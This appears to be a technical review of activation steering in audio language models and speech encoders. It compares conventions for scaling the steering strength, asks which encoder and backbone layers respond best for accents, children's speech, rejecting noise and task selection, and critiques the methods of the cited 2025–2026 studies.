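The next block reads the stream after normalisation. The added vector makes up 10/√(10² + 10²), or 0.71, of the normalised length in the short stream and 10/√(100² + 10²), or 0.10, in the long one, so the same push is about seven times as strong in the short stream. The effect varies almost as much within LLaMA-Omni, where a vector of length 5 at right angles to the stream would turn it by 45 degrees at block 8 and by 6 or 7 degrees at the last block.

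Suppose we add a vector of size 10 at an early layer, where the residual stream also has size 10, and the stream grows to 100 by the final layer. If nothing cancels the vector along the way, it makes up a tenth of the final stream, just as it would if we had added it at the end. Its direct contribution to the output is the same in both cases, so the difference between an early and a late edit comes from what the layers in between do with the vector.

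### Four ways to set the strength

The oldest convention is h' = h + αv, where v is the raw mean difference. Turner and colleagues used this form with a single pair of prompts, and *Steering Awareness* (2025) keeps the vector's natural length so that the data determine its size. The unit Δ in the speaking-rate study by Verdini and colleagues is similar, since the data also determine its size at each layer.

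Other researchers first scale the vector to length 1:

h' = h + αv/‖v‖

Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026) say in *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models* that this makes strength comparable across layers, but it only makes the length of the push comparable, not its size relative to the residual stream.

A third convention makes the push a fraction c of the stream's typical length r at that layer:

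h' = h + c · r · v/‖v‖

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) sets r to the median activation length at each layer of Moshi, a spoken-dialogue model, then reduces the push with depth in a three-layer schedule. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the length of each token's own activation. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) uses the length of the mean activation, which can be much shorter than the mean length. For example, the activations (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have length 5, but their mean, (3, 0), has length 3.

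The choice of r matters most when activations in the same layer vary widely in length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found much more of this variation in Gemma models than in Llama or Qwen models. In audio language models, activation lengths also differ between speech and text positions. Suppose the speech activations are 45 times as long as the text activations, and we apply a push a tenth as long as the speech activations at both kinds of position. If the push is at right angles to the activations, it turns the speech activations by 6 degrees and the text activations by 77 degrees.

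The fourth convention restores the activation's original length after the edit:

h'' = h' · ‖h‖ / ‖h'‖

Rescaling doesn't correct for depth, because it leaves the angle unchanged. It only changes how much later additions count. An output of length 2 counts for more against a stream of length 10 than against the stream of length 14.1 in the first worked example. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* found that text models behaved very similarly with and without rescaling, which fits this reasoning.

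The table below, again with illustrative numbers, shows how a sweep at one strength can mislead. The early layer has a stream of length 10 and a raw vector of length 2. The late layer has a stream of length 100 and a raw vector of length 40. Every push is at right angles to the stream. We assume that both layers respond equally to the same turn and that a turn of more than 25 degrees garbles the output.

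| Convention | Strength | Turn at the early layer | Turn at the late layer | Layer that looks best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean difference | 1 | 11° | 22° | Late |
| Raw mean difference | 1.5 | 17° | 31°, garbled | Early |
| Unit vector | 2 | 11° | 1° | Early |
| Unit vector | 20 | 63°, garbled | 11° | Late |
| Fraction of the stream's length | 0.2 | 11° | 11° | Neither |
| Raw mean difference, then rescaling | 1 | 11° | 22° | Late |
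| Raw mean difference, then rescaling | 1.5 | 17° | 31°, garbled | Early |

By construction, neither layer is better, but which one looks better depends on the convention and the strength. The best layers in a real sweep can also change with strength. In Sun and colleagues' accent experiments, raising the strength from 2 to 5 moved the best layers for native accents from late to middle. If growth of the stream were the only cause, they should have moved later, so something else must be involved.

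The fraction convention is also biased. In the example, it adds a vector of length 2 at the early layer and 20 at the late one. When the stream reaches length 100, the early vector directly contributes 2% of it and the late one 20%. If the direct contribution matters most, this convention favours late layers.

Measuring a push in units of the stream's length can produce extreme pushes if someone reuses a coefficient from another convention. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered fear in a model of images and text, where the streams at layers 22–24 had lengths of about 244 to 391 and the steering vectors had lengths of 33 to 59. A strength of 1 in units of the stream's length would therefore be about seven times the difference found in the data. That is a good reason to use a smaller fraction, but it doesn't count against the unit itself.

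These problems affect the evidence about which layers can steer speaking rate. Verdini and colleagues compared layers at k = ±2, measured in units of each layer's gap between slow and fast speech. If that gap is small in the early layers, the push there was small too, which may partly explain why it had no effect. Converting all the pushes to relative strength would require the gap and the stream's length at every layer.

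### Do deeper layers need less strength?

In models with the equations above, normalisation acts on a copy of the hidden state, so an added vector doesn't shrink each time it passes a layer. Researchers use grids of layers and strengths to switch an audio language model between tasks, and such a grid may suggest that deeper layers need a smaller coefficient. One explanation is that fewer layers remain to renormalise the edit, but taken literally, this is wrong for these models.

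The residual stream grows as it passes through the layers, which reduces the added vector's share of it. Later layers may also actively cancel the vector, as they did with speaker sex in wav2vec 2.0 Large. Growth alone can't give deep layers an advantage when the push has a fixed length, because the vector's share of the final stream is the same wherever it is added. Cancellation could give them an advantage, because an early edit passes through more layers that might undo it.

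Sun and colleagues also use the number of remaining layers to explain the opposite result. They suggest that late edits to the speech encoder work poorly because too few layers remain to reorganise the added direction. Both explanations could be true in different models, but we can't tell which applies from the layer count.

With raw mean differences, a simpler possibility is that the vector gets longer with depth. *Angular Steering* found that activations for harmful and harmless prompts moved further apart with depth in all the models it tested. The vectors in *FearCaut-Qwen* also vary in length by a factor of 1.8 across three layers. In the example behind the table, an 11-degree turn needs a coefficient of 1 at the early layer but only 0.5 at the late one, even though the late layer is no more responsive.

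*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) defines the quantity that separates these explanations:

η = |α| · m / r

Here m is the mean length of the steering vectors at a layer and r is the typical length of the stream there. To decide between the explanations, we would find the best coefficient α at each layer and convert it to η. If α falls with depth but η stays constant, the lower coefficient reflects only the lengths of the vector and the stream. If η falls too, deeper layers respond to a smaller relative push. Researchers should also report m and r separately, because the absolute length αm determines the vector's direct contribution to the output.

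A fall in η still wouldn't show that later layers cancel early edits. To test that, we would compare runs with and without the edit and measure how much of their difference along the steering vector remains at the last layer. If later layers do cancel early edits, a smaller share of the difference should remain for early edits than for late ones.

Experiments that scale the push to the length of the residual stream's activations still find differences between layers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* steered a text model towards mentioning owls, testing all 28 layers at three strengths with 300 completions per condition. At each strength, the push was the same fraction of the activations' length at every layer, but steering weakened past the best layer, and the paper does not explain why.

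*Look Before You Steer* (2026) also scales the push with the length of the stream. In a text model with 2 billion parameters, that length was about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24, where steering collapsed. The paper attributes the collapse to the push, which was 2.5 times as long at layer 24. But the push was about the same relative to the stream, so its length alone doesn't explain the collapse. In a model with 9 billion parameters, most of the features tested at layer 36 (relative depth 0.86) needed larger coefficients than the study had tried. This counts against a general rule that deeper layers need less strength.

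### Several layers at once

Editing several layers increases the total push as well as changing where it acts. Three vectors of length 10 add to 30 if they point the same way, and to about 17 if they are at right angles. Adding mean differences at several layers can also apply the same change twice. Suppose an edit at layer 8 moves neutral speech to the mean for angry speech, and the layers above carry the change forward. By layer 24, the activation is already at the angry mean, so adding that layer's full difference overshoots. A fair comparison between single-layer and multi-layer edits therefore needs to match the total push, or at least tune the strength separately for each.

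Comparing upper and lower groups of layers helps to separate the effect of the layers' position from the effect of how many are steered. *SALSA* (2026), which learns steering vectors to adapt speech recognition, makes this comparison in two audio language models. In Qwen2-Audio, steering more of the upper encoder layers approached the result of steering the whole encoder, while steering only the earliest layers helped little. Speech in Twi, a language of Ghana, showed the opposite pattern, so the effect of layer position isn't the same for all speech.

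The number of layers edited can also be used to control the strength of an intervention. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) found that editing more layers of a text model moved its activations gradually further, whereas raising the strength at a fixed set of layers had nearly all its effect at once and then levelled off. The levelling off may occur because the method scales attention keys, and attention weights can't exceed 1. The result may therefore not carry over to steering vectors, which are added to the activations.

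### Pushes that repeat during generation

In an autoregressive speech generator, the push is repeated at every token. Verdini and colleagues used the version of Qwen3-TTS that produces 12.5 frames per second, so a four-second sentence receives 50 pushes and a twenty-second passage receives 250.

An edited token affects later tokens by two routes. The model feeds the chosen token back in as input, and the attention blocks above the edit read the altered activations directly. In a 28-layer model, 26 layers can read those activations after an edit at layer 2, but only one can after an edit at layer 27. The effect of an early edit can therefore accumulate over more layers, although it also depends on whether those layers use the information.

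Because the effect of adding a vector accumulates, the coefficient is a poor guide to total strength. Verdini and colleagues sped up Qwen3-TTS to 1.30 times normal speed with k = 0.79 by adding the vector at each token, and to 1.25 times with k = 1.16 by clamping, which resets the coordinate to a target. In MOSS-TTS, adding needed the larger coefficient, 0.99 against 0.66 for clamping at similar speeds, so there is no fixed conversion between the two rules. They also point out that an average over a short utterance hides the drift that adding causes. A layer that looks good in a sweep on short sentences may therefore fail on a long passage.

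Emotion steering in Moshi may show a similar build-up. When Kuli steered the model towards sadness, a classifier gave sadness an average probability of 0.36 over the first 1.2 seconds and 0.65 over whole clips. But the classifier had more audio to judge in the whole clips, and it tends to label silence as sad, so build-up isn't the only possible cause of the increase.

In diffusion and flow-matching generators, the number of pushes depends on how many steps the experimenter edits, not on how long the sentence is.

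## Which encoder layers should be steered to improve recognition?

The evidence best supports steering the upper half of the encoder to make transcripts more accurate. In three 2026 studies, steering the earliest layers did little or made recognition collapse. The best layers within the upper half differed between studies. Steering for accents works most reliably just past the encoder's middle, children's speech and mixed Mandarin and English benefit from edits across most of the upper half, and the last layer works best for stopping Whisper from transcribing noise. The accent study reports the most striking gains, but its test probably exaggerates them.

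### Accents respond just past the middle

Sun and colleagues steered the 32-layer encoder of Qwen2-Audio, numbering its layers from 0 to 31. They used five native accents from the VCTK collection (Scottish, Irish, Northern Irish, Canadian and South African) and three non-native accents from L2-ARCTIC (Arabic, Hindi and Spanish). For each accent, they formed 1,000 pairs in which an accented speaker and a standard speaker read the same sentence, so that differences in wording would not affect the comparison.

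They began by measuring how strongly each layer responds to an accent. At one layer, they averaged each recording's activations over time and subtracted one group's mean from the other's. They added this difference at every time step, ran the remaining encoder layers and the projector, and averaged the projector's output over time. The accent alignment score is the change in cosine similarity to the other recording in the pair:

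AAS = cos(edited, target) − cos(unedited, target)

Two speakers also differ in timbre and rhythm, so a vector that only turned one voice into another would raise this score too. Sun and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure on 500 pairs of speakers with the same accent and subtracted that score from the first. For example, if an edit raises similarity by 0.04 across accents and by 0.01 within one accent, the accent-specific part is 0.03.

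Accent-specific alignment was low in layers 0–14, reached a first peak near layer 15 and was highest from layer 21 on. The layers ranked differently by WER. For the WER test, the researchers scaled each vector to length 1 and tried strengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 at every layer, for a total of 128 settings per accent. They computed the vectors from 80% of the speakers and tested on the rest, with no sentence in both groups.

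Steering layers 0–14 barely changed WER. Steering layers 15–19 lowered it most consistently, by up to about 30 percentage points for native accents and about 5 for non-native ones. Layers 20–30 gave erratic results, and steering layer 31 made recognition much worse for every accent. Sun and colleagues report the increase at layer 31 for non-native accents as about 4.0, without a unit. Since they describe a collapse, the figure probably means 400 percentage points, or four extra errors per spoken word, rather than 4 points.

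The alignment score may favour late layers for a reason unrelated to recognition. It measures the edit at the projector, and a late edit has few layers in which to fade. Subtracting the same-accent score removes only part of this advantage, because the difference between accents also fades less when fewer layers remain. The score also averages over time, so it can rise even if individual words become less distinct.

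Probes also point to the late layers. Glazer and colleagues found that accent was easiest to read at layer 22 of the Whisper encoder from which Qwen2-Audio's encoder was copied. *Categorize Early, Integrate Late* (Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues, 2026) probed 24 encoders and found that accent probing peaked at a relative depth of 0.71 in the same Whisper encoder. The steering window, layers 15–19, is earlier, at 0.50–0.63. Choosing layers by either probing or alignment would therefore have meant steering too late in the encoder.

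The best layers to steer are less certain for native accents than for non-native ones. The middle layers were the best choice overall for non-native accents, but for native accents they outperformed the late layers only at strength 5, the highest tested. Sun and colleagues stopped there because the deeper layers had become unstable, so the best strength for the middle layers may be higher.

### A test built from errors

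The study compares steering with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added weights. The table gives WER for each accent.

| Accent | Pairs for fine-tuning | Unedited | Steered | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish | 197 | 26.7% | 6.8% | 9.3% |
| Irish | 87 | 31.9% | 6.4% | 30.3% |
| Northern Irish | 49 | 36.3% | 6.6% | 31.6% |
| Canadian | 51 | 37.3% | 3.5% | 32.6% |
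| South African | 44 | 29.9% | 4.4% | 27.1% |
| Arabic | 802 | 18.1% | 10.1% | 7.2% |
| Hindi | 790 | 14.3% | 10.2% | 7.8% |
| Spanish | 796 | 15.3% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

Fine-tuning works better for the three accents with about 800 training pairs, and steering works better for the others, often by a wide margin. But the gains are hard to interpret because Sun and colleagues chose the 200 test utterances per accent after running the unedited model, taking 100 it had transcribed perfectly and 100 in which it had made at least one error.

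A test like this can give too little weight to the harm steering does to good transcripts. If steering repairs half of the faulty transcripts and spoils a tenth of the perfect ones, then on the balanced test, with 100 of each, it repairs 50 and spoils 10, leaving 40 fewer faulty transcripts. On 200 ordinary utterances, where only 20 transcripts start out faulty, it repairs 10 and spoils 18, leaving 8 more faulty transcripts than before.

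All of the unedited model's errors come from the faulty half. If both halves have similar numbers of words, a WER of 37% for the Canadian accent therefore means about 75% within that half, which is high for an accent alone to cause. Qwen2-Audio may often have been inventing text, answering the speaker or otherwise not transcribing, and many kinds of steering vector might have returned it to the task. Steering with a random vector of the same length, or with a vector between two speakers of the same accent, would test this. Sun and colleagues used their same-accent control only for alignment, not for WER.

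They probably also chose the layer and strength on the utterances they scored. They used the same 200 utterances for the sweep and for the comparison with fine-tuning, describe no separate set for choosing the settings, and don't name the layer or strength behind the steered results. The best of 128 settings looks good partly by luck. If no setting had any effect and the measured WERs varied independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would still appear about 2.6 points better than the unedited model. Luck of that size can't explain a 34-point fall, but it could explain steering's 2.5-point lead over fine-tuning on the Scottish accent.

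The claim that steering needs very little data is also doubtful. Each steering vector came from 1,000 sampled pairs, while fine-tuning used between 44 and 802. The 1,000 pairs may combine the same few recordings in different ways, but the study doesn't explain why the numbers differ. It also doesn't report the fine-tuning settings. Its ranking of layers is more trustworthy than the size of its gains, because it tested every layer on the same utterances and the pattern recurred across accents.

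### Learned vectors favour the upper layers

Few speech collections contain pairs of speakers reading the same sentence. *SALSA* doesn't need such pairs because it learns its vectors from ordinary transcribed speech. It trains one vector for each encoder layer and keeps the model's weights fixed. After adding a vector to a layer's activation, it rescales the result to the activation's original norm.

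Training adjusts the vectors to make the correct transcript more probable. Qwen2-Audio's encoder has 32 layers, so one 1,280-number vector per layer makes 40,960 trainable numbers. Training also sets the vectors' lengths, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose a steering strength separately.

With 2,000 training utterances, WER on the OGI collection of children's speech fell from 20.5% to 12.1%. On RSR, recordings from a language screening task for young schoolchildren, it fell from 28.6% to 15.8%. For Russian, training on only 200 utterances cut WER from 87.5% to 28.3%. On MyST, in which children talk with a virtual science tutor, WER fell from 30.5% without steering to 24.9% after training on 500 utterances, but rose to 59.0% after training on 5,000. The researchers suggest that one set of vectors can't suit such varied speakers. That could explain why the gains stop, but not why training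 on more data makes recognition worse than it is without steering.

To compare depths, they steered progressively larger groups of encoder layers, starting from the bottom or the top, in Qwen2-Audio and in Granite-Speech 8B, an audio language model from IBM. The table gives WER, except for mixed Mandarin and English, where the error rate counts Mandarin by character.

| Model | Layers steered | Children (OGI) | Mandarin and English | Russian | Twi |
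|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | None | 20.5% | 88.5% | 87.5% | 108.4% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Lowest 16 | 18.7% | 85.2% | 88.1% | 107.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Highest 4 | 16.6% | 85.1% | 64.0% | 108.6% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Highest 8 | 15.3% | 73.9% | 25.2% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Highest 16 | 12.4% | 51.1% | 23.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | All 32 | 12.1% | 47.4% | 23.7% | 88.8% |
| Granite-Speech | None | 28.1% | 88.0% | Not given | Not given |
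| Granite-Speech | Lowest 8 | 20.5% | 85.8% | 111.9% | 100.1% |
| Granite-Speech | Highest 8 | 13.7% | 87.2% | 104.6% | 111.8% |
| Granite-Speech | All 16 | 11.7% | 86.9% | 91.5% | 115.4% |

In Qwen2-Audio, steering the upper half of the encoder gives nearly the whole benefit. The lower half has just as many layers, so the number of edited layers can't explain this. For mixed speech, much of the gain appears only when steering extends from the highest 8 layers to the highest 16. The added layers are 16–23 in the accent study's numbering, so they overlap its window. For Russian, steering more than the highest 8 adds little. The researchers never steered a middle band on its own, so their results can't directly confirm the accent window.

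The pattern is weaker in Granite-Speech. On the OGI recordings, steering the lower half achieves 47% of the improvement from steering every layer, compared with 21% in Qwen2-Audio. (The paper describes this encoder as having 10 blocks, but its layer comparison covers 16.)

In Granite-Speech, the order reversed for Twi, a language absent from both models' training data. Steering the lowest 8 layers gave a WER of 100.1%, compared with 111.8% for the highest 8. This is weak evidence for a general rule because the test has only 30 utterances, all the error rates are at least 100%, and steering the upper layers worked slightly better with groups of one, two or four layers. In Qwen2-Audio, steering the upper layers also helped most with Twi.

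Steering the language backbone gained much less than steering the encoder. On RSR, where Qwen2-Audio's WER was 28.6% without an edit, the researchers compared the two at several amounts of training data:

| Training utterances | Encoder | Backbone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 27.3% | 27.4% | 24.8% |
| 100 | 23.2% | 26.4% | 22.7% |
| 2,000 | 15.8% | 24.8% | 16.6% |
| 13,222 | 14.9% | 25.9% | 19.9% |

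Steering both the encoder and the backbone worked best when there was little data, but did worse than steering the encoder alone when there was plenty. The backbone vectors were applied only at the audio positions, so the experiment doesn't rule out larger gains from steering at the instruction or answer positions. It also didn't compare the learned vectors with LoRA, only with a method that adds similar transcribed recordings to the prompt.

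### Stopping Whisper from transcribing noise

Aparin and colleagues steered the encoders of Whisper small and Whisper large-v3 to stop the models from inventing transcripts for noise. They mainly steered the last layer, where probes predicted these errors best.

Their ordinary steering vector is the mean activation for noises that Whisper rejects minus the mean for noises that it accepts as speech. Both groups consist of noise, so nothing in the vector's construction protects real speech. The alternative edits a few features of a sparse autoencoder:

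z' = z + α · s · z̄

Here z is a feature's value, z̄ is its average over the training noises, and s is −1 for features that predict a false transcript and +1 for features that predict rejection. At α = 3, a feature with s = +1, a value of 0 and an average of 0.4 moves to 1.2. The researchers also tried multiplying features, but multiplication can't change a feature whose value is 0. They chose settings that edit 25 features in Whisper small and 10 in large-v3.

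In Whisper small, editing sparse features at the last layer worked far better than using the ordinary steering vector, and the difference is as clear in large-v3. The table gives the share of noise recordings that the model accepted as speech, the word error rate (WER) on clean and on harder English, and the character error rate on Chinese.

| Edit in Whisper large-v3 | Noise accepted | Clean English | Difficult English | Chinese |
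|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Ordinary vector, layer 32 | 82.4% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Sparse features, layer 26 | 55.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% | 21.5% |
| Sparse features, layer 32 | 29.0% | 2.4% | 4.9% | 42.9% |
| Sparse features, layers 26 and 32 | 27.3% | 3.7% | 7.6% | 59.9% |

Layer 32, the last layer, is clearly better to steer than layer 26 for this purpose, although Aparin and colleagues tuned the strength only at layer 32. Steering layer 26 as well hardly reduces false transcripts further, and steering both layers nearly doubles WER on difficult English compared with no edit. In their summary, they quote the result for both layers and call the loss on speech small, but that description fits steering layer 32 alone much better.

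The ordinary vector isn't always so weak. *AudioSAE*, an earlier paper by Aparin and colleagues, found that an ordinary vector computed from a single noise collection cut false detections in Whisper small from 37% to 22%, with a WER of 5.3% on clean speech. That paper defined false detections more narrowly than the later study, in which steering layers 6, 9 and 12 of Whisper small together lowered the rate to 40.6% but raised WER on clean English from 3.5% to 5.0% and the Chinese error rate from 22.0% to 62.4%.

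Aparin and colleagues also compared their results with Calm-Whisper, which changes a few attention heads in the decoder instead of the encoder. Without edits, large-v3 accepted 96.0% of one collection of city sounds as speech. Switching off the heads cut this to 24.1%, and fine-tuning them cut it to 15.5% with almost no loss on speech. Editing sparse features at encoder layer 32 cut it to 30.7%. The comparison somewhat favours Calm-Whisper, which used this collection to find its heads, while Aparin and colleagues tuned their edits on other noises.

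### Why accents, languages and noise may need different depths

The studies conflict most over the last layer. Steering it (layer 31) severely damaged recognition in the accent study, but *SALSA* steered only that layer of Qwen2-Audio with a learned vector, and WER on the OGI recordings fell slightly, from 20.5% to 20.1%. In Whisper, sparse features work best at the last layer. The layer can therefore tolerate an edit, and the collapse in the accent study depends on the vector and its strength.

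The results are more consistent for early layers, where steering helped little or did harm. Accent vectors did almost nothing in layers 0–14, learned vectors gained little in the lower half of Qwen2-Audio's encoder, and editing sparse features in Whisper small's first layer ruined recognition. Any explanation of why the most effective depths differ between studies is tentative, because the studies also differ in their models, vectors and how many layers they edited at once.

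An accent changes the sounds of a word, so steering may need to correct them before the encoder identifies the word. Roll and colleagues found that speech sounds were easiest to decode at a relative depth of 0.60 in Whisper large-v3, which is within the range where accent steering worked. According to *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026), earlier probing studies found the middle of Whisper's encoder especially informative about accented and pathological speech.

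In *Analyzing Speech Condition Effects in Dysarthric ASR*, Muthu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of chosen layers instead of adding vectors. They trained LoRA adapters in Whisper small on Mandarin speech from people with dysarthria, a disorder that makes articulation imprecise. Adapting only layer 7 of 12 cut the character error rate from 90.0% to 68.6%, within 7% (relative) of the rate from adapting the whole encoder. Adapting layers 5–8 together came within 3%. But adapting other single layers gave rates of about 70%, and the results for each layer had a standard deviation of about 8 points across training runs. Adapting one layer is evidently enough for most of the gain, but that layer may not have to be layer 7.

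The best layers to steer may depend on what the encoder has already learned about a language. Qwen2-Audio's encoder and backbone were both trained on Russian, so steering may only need to put existing information into a form that the backbone can use, which can happen near the top of the encoder. For Twi, the encoder may lack suitable features in its upper layers, and *SALSA* suggests that the lower layers then need to change. *Adapting Where It Matters* (Xiao, Holden and Dang, 2026) offers a loose parallel from the decoder of Whisper large-v2. Probes identified the language almost perfectly in the early and late layers, but with only about 93% accuracy around layer 17 of 32. The same dip appeared for ten languages absent from training, and Xiao and colleagues concluded that the early and late layers need the most adaptation. They probed and fine-tuned these layers but didn't steer them.

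The encoder's design may matter as much as the language. Granite-Speech uses a Conformer, a transformer with a convolution added to each block, and Roll and colleagues found that speech sounds become readable in earlier layers of Conformers. In a smaller Granite-Speech model, they were most readable at a relative depth of 0.23, which might be why lower layers matter more in that family. Individual peaks should be treated with caution, however, because Roll and colleagues put the peak for wav2vec 2.0 Large at 0.01, the bottom of the stack, while Pasad and colleagues found phonetic peaks at 0.46 and above.

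Rejecting noise requires one decision about a whole recording, not corrections to particular sounds. Whisper's decoder reads the encoder's last layer, so an edit there can influence that decision without passing through later layers that might undo it. The difficulty is leaving speech intact, which seems to depend more on the choice of features than on the depth, since recognition of Chinese suffered at both layer 26 and layer 32.

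## Which layers of the language model steer how speech is understood?

The evidence best supports steering the middle layers of the language backbone to change what a model does with speech, such as whether it transcribes a recording or names the speaker's emotion. There is less evidence than for the encoder, because several studies edited only the last layers, or all layers together, and so can't compare depths. In *SALSA*, steering the backbone helped much less than steering the encoder, but the goal was to make transcripts more accurate, not to change the task.

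### A task direction from contrasting instructions

Baroudi and colleagues steered Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, an open model from Microsoft, towards a task without giving the models an instruction. They computed the direction for transcription by taking the mean activation for instructions to transcribe and subtracting the mean for instructions to do other tasks, such as translating. They used the same 300 audio clips for both means and recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt.

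Sharing the clips may not remove everything that is specific to the audio. Suppose the activation for clip a and instruction p is

h(a, p) = u(a) + w(p) + e(a, p)

where u depends only on the clip, w only on the instruction and e on the combination. Both means contain the same clips, so u cancels exactly. The part from e may remain, because an instruction to transcribe could affect a Russian recording differently from an English one. In practice this seems to matter little. Directions from English audiobooks alone and from a five-language collection alone gave WERs of 8.31% and 8.58% on the audiobooks.

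The table gives results for Qwen2-Audio on LibriSpeech, the audiobook collection, and on Common Voice, the five-language collection, where the measure is character error rate. The random vector has the same length as the task vector. Results in rows with a prompt are averages over three wordings of the prompt.

| Prompt | Vector | LibriSpeech WER | Common Voice error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 239.9% | 159.7% |
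| No | Random | 196.7% | 178.1% |
| No | Task, text positions only | 14.90% | 48.8% |
| No | Task, text and audio positions | 8.35% | 39.5% |
| Yes | None | 4.18% | 28.6% |
| Yes | Random | 4.31% | 29.7% |
| Yes | Task, text and audio positions | 3.75% | 25.7% |

The vector clearly carries the task instruction, since the model fails at the task with a random vector. Adding the task vector at both audio and text positions cut word error rate by 44% compared with text positions alone. A prompt works better than the vector, and using both works best. The vector also made results depend less on the prompt's wording. The standard deviation across the three prompts fell from 0.49 to 0.19 points on LibriSpeech and from 2.1 to 1.4 on Common Voice.

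For emotion recognition in Qwen2-Audio, accuracy was 70.0% with a prompt, 63.2% with the vector and 74.2% with both. Audio captioning was an exception, with the vector alone doing best. It scored 0.43 on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions, compared with 0.26 for the prompt and 0.30 for both. Baroudi and colleagues point out that Qwen2-Audio tends to describe a recording when it has no instruction, which helps the vector. In Phi-4-Multimodal, the captioning vector alone scored 0.06, compared with 0.18 for the prompt.

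Steering without a prompt also beat LoRA fine-tuning on LibriSpeech, but the fine-tuned model was a weak baseline. It received no prompt either, and it overfitted its few hundred training clips.

### Why layers 10 to 16?

Baroudi and colleagues searched over layers and steering strengths using training clips and no prompt. In Qwen2-Audio, layers 10 to 16 of 32 (a relative depth of 0.31 to 0.50) were effective for both transcription and emotion recognition, and results weakened gradually on either side. They offer a reason why deeper layers need less steering strength, but don't explain why the effective layers cluster in the middle.

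One likely reason for the lower edge is that early layers don't yet have a good task direction. Chat prompts usually end with the same marker whatever the instruction is, so the embedding of the last token is identical for every instruction and the difference between the means is zero. Attention has to bring information about the instruction to the last position before a task direction can be extracted there. Because the strength multiplies the raw difference, a small difference in early layers also produces a small push.

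The upper edge may reflect when the model gathers information from the audio. Chen and colleagues found that information about the speaker's emotion had mostly reached the last position of Qwen2-Audio by layer 9, and that the sentiment of the words was easiest to read at layer 17. If a task vector is added at a later layer, the model may already have gathered information for a different task.

These explanations are guesses, and the study can't test them because it always adds a vector at the layer it came from. Adding the layer 13 vector at layer 3 would show whether early layers are poor places to add a vector or only poor places to extract one. The layer search also used no prompt, so the best layer for reinforcing a prompt could be different.

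### Starting a task and stopping it

Two kinds of error explain many of the worst transcripts. Often the model transcribes the speech correctly, then fails to stop and invents a continuation. Ten extra words after a perfect ten-word transcript give a word error rate (WER) of 100%. Adding a prompt prevents these continuations. The model also sometimes writes Russian or Arabic in Latin letters, which raises the WER even when the words are right.

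Baroudi and colleagues corrected the script with a second vector, derived from written translation prompts and added at a separate layer. It cut Phi-4-Multimodal's error rate on Russian from 91.4% to 62.2%. In Qwen2-Audio, it cut the error rate on Arabic from 45.9% to 40.5% but barely changed the rate on Russian.

Stopping may need a separate direction too. *LATENT-IM* (Avsian, Dokme and colleagues, 2026) found one in recorded conversations by comparing turns after which the speaker gave way with turns after which the same speaker continued. Adding this direction shortened the average reply from 24.9 words to 10.4, and subtracting it lengthened the average to 71.3. This shows that a model can represent when to stop separately from what to say, but nobody has tried the direction on runaway transcripts, and the end of a conversational turn isn't quite the same as the end of a recording.

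### Conversational moves work best at different layers

*LATENT-IM* mainly aims to choose what a reply does in a conversation. In its main dataset, one person describes a route on a map and another tries to draw it. The second person's replies can acknowledge an instruction, check it, ask for new information, volunteer an explanation or answer a question. Models received the transcript as well as the audio.

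To find a direction for each move, Avsian and colleagues used the change in activation from the token before the reply to its first token. They didn't simply subtract means. After reducing the activations to at most 128 dimensions, they calculated

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(mean for the move − mean for other moves)

where Σ describes how much activations vary within each group. Suppose the difference in means is (2, 2), and the two uncorrelated dimensions have variances of 4 and 1. The direction is then (0.5, 2), which favours the steadier second dimension.

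For each move, they first steered every layer with a push of 0.1 times its typical activation length and picked the layer where this most increased the move's probability. They then tuned the strength at that layer. On held-out map dialogues with Qwen2.5-Omni, they compared steering at the chosen layers with steering at fixed depths. BLEU measures overlap with the wording of the human reply.

| Layer steered | Replies with the intended move | BLEU |
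|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0.11 |
| Early | 25% | 0.10 |
| Middle | 48% | 0.19 |
| Late | 47% | 0.09 |
| Chosen for each move | 65% | 0.18 |

Steering early layers worked worse than not steering at all. Steering middle and late layers produced the intended move about equally often, but the replies from late steering shared much less wording with the human replies. Choosing a separate layer for each move probably helps less than it appears to, because the tests that steered at a fixed depth seem to have kept steering strengths tuned for other layers.

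A language model classified the move each reply made, and its labels had also guided the choice of layers and steering strengths. These labels matched the majority of human annotators on 73.9% of 500 replies. The model's labels and the annotators' ranked the methods in nearly the same order, so the comparison between methods is fairly reliable even if the individual percentages are not.

The directions can interfere with each other. Steering hard enough towards a short reply cut the success rate of the "explain" move from 76% to 28%. The full system therefore steers length only for moves that people usually make in a few words.

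### Reasoning vectors in the last few layers

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to work through a problem in steps before answering. Ieong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Hidden States*, tried to strengthen it in models answering spoken maths and science questions. To make a steering vector, they took the activation at the end of a prompt with a step-by-step cue and subtracted the activation without the cue. They added this vector at the last one to five layers and rescaled each activation to its original length.

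The best vector on average came from 100 written maths problems, with no speech at all:

| Model | Step-by-step prompt | With text-derived vector | Last layers steered | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Mini | 50.7% | 52.8% | 4 | 0.025 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 57.9% | 60.4% | 3 | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.7% | 78.5% | 3 | 0.05 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 31.5% | 35.9% | 5 | 0.1 |

A strength of 0.025 adds only a fortieth of the change that the cue makes. An edit this small can still change an occasional word, and each changed word affects the reasoning that follows. This may be how an edit in the last layers of Qwen2.5-Omni affects reasoning, even though Wang and colleagues found that steering emotion in those layers had almost no effect.

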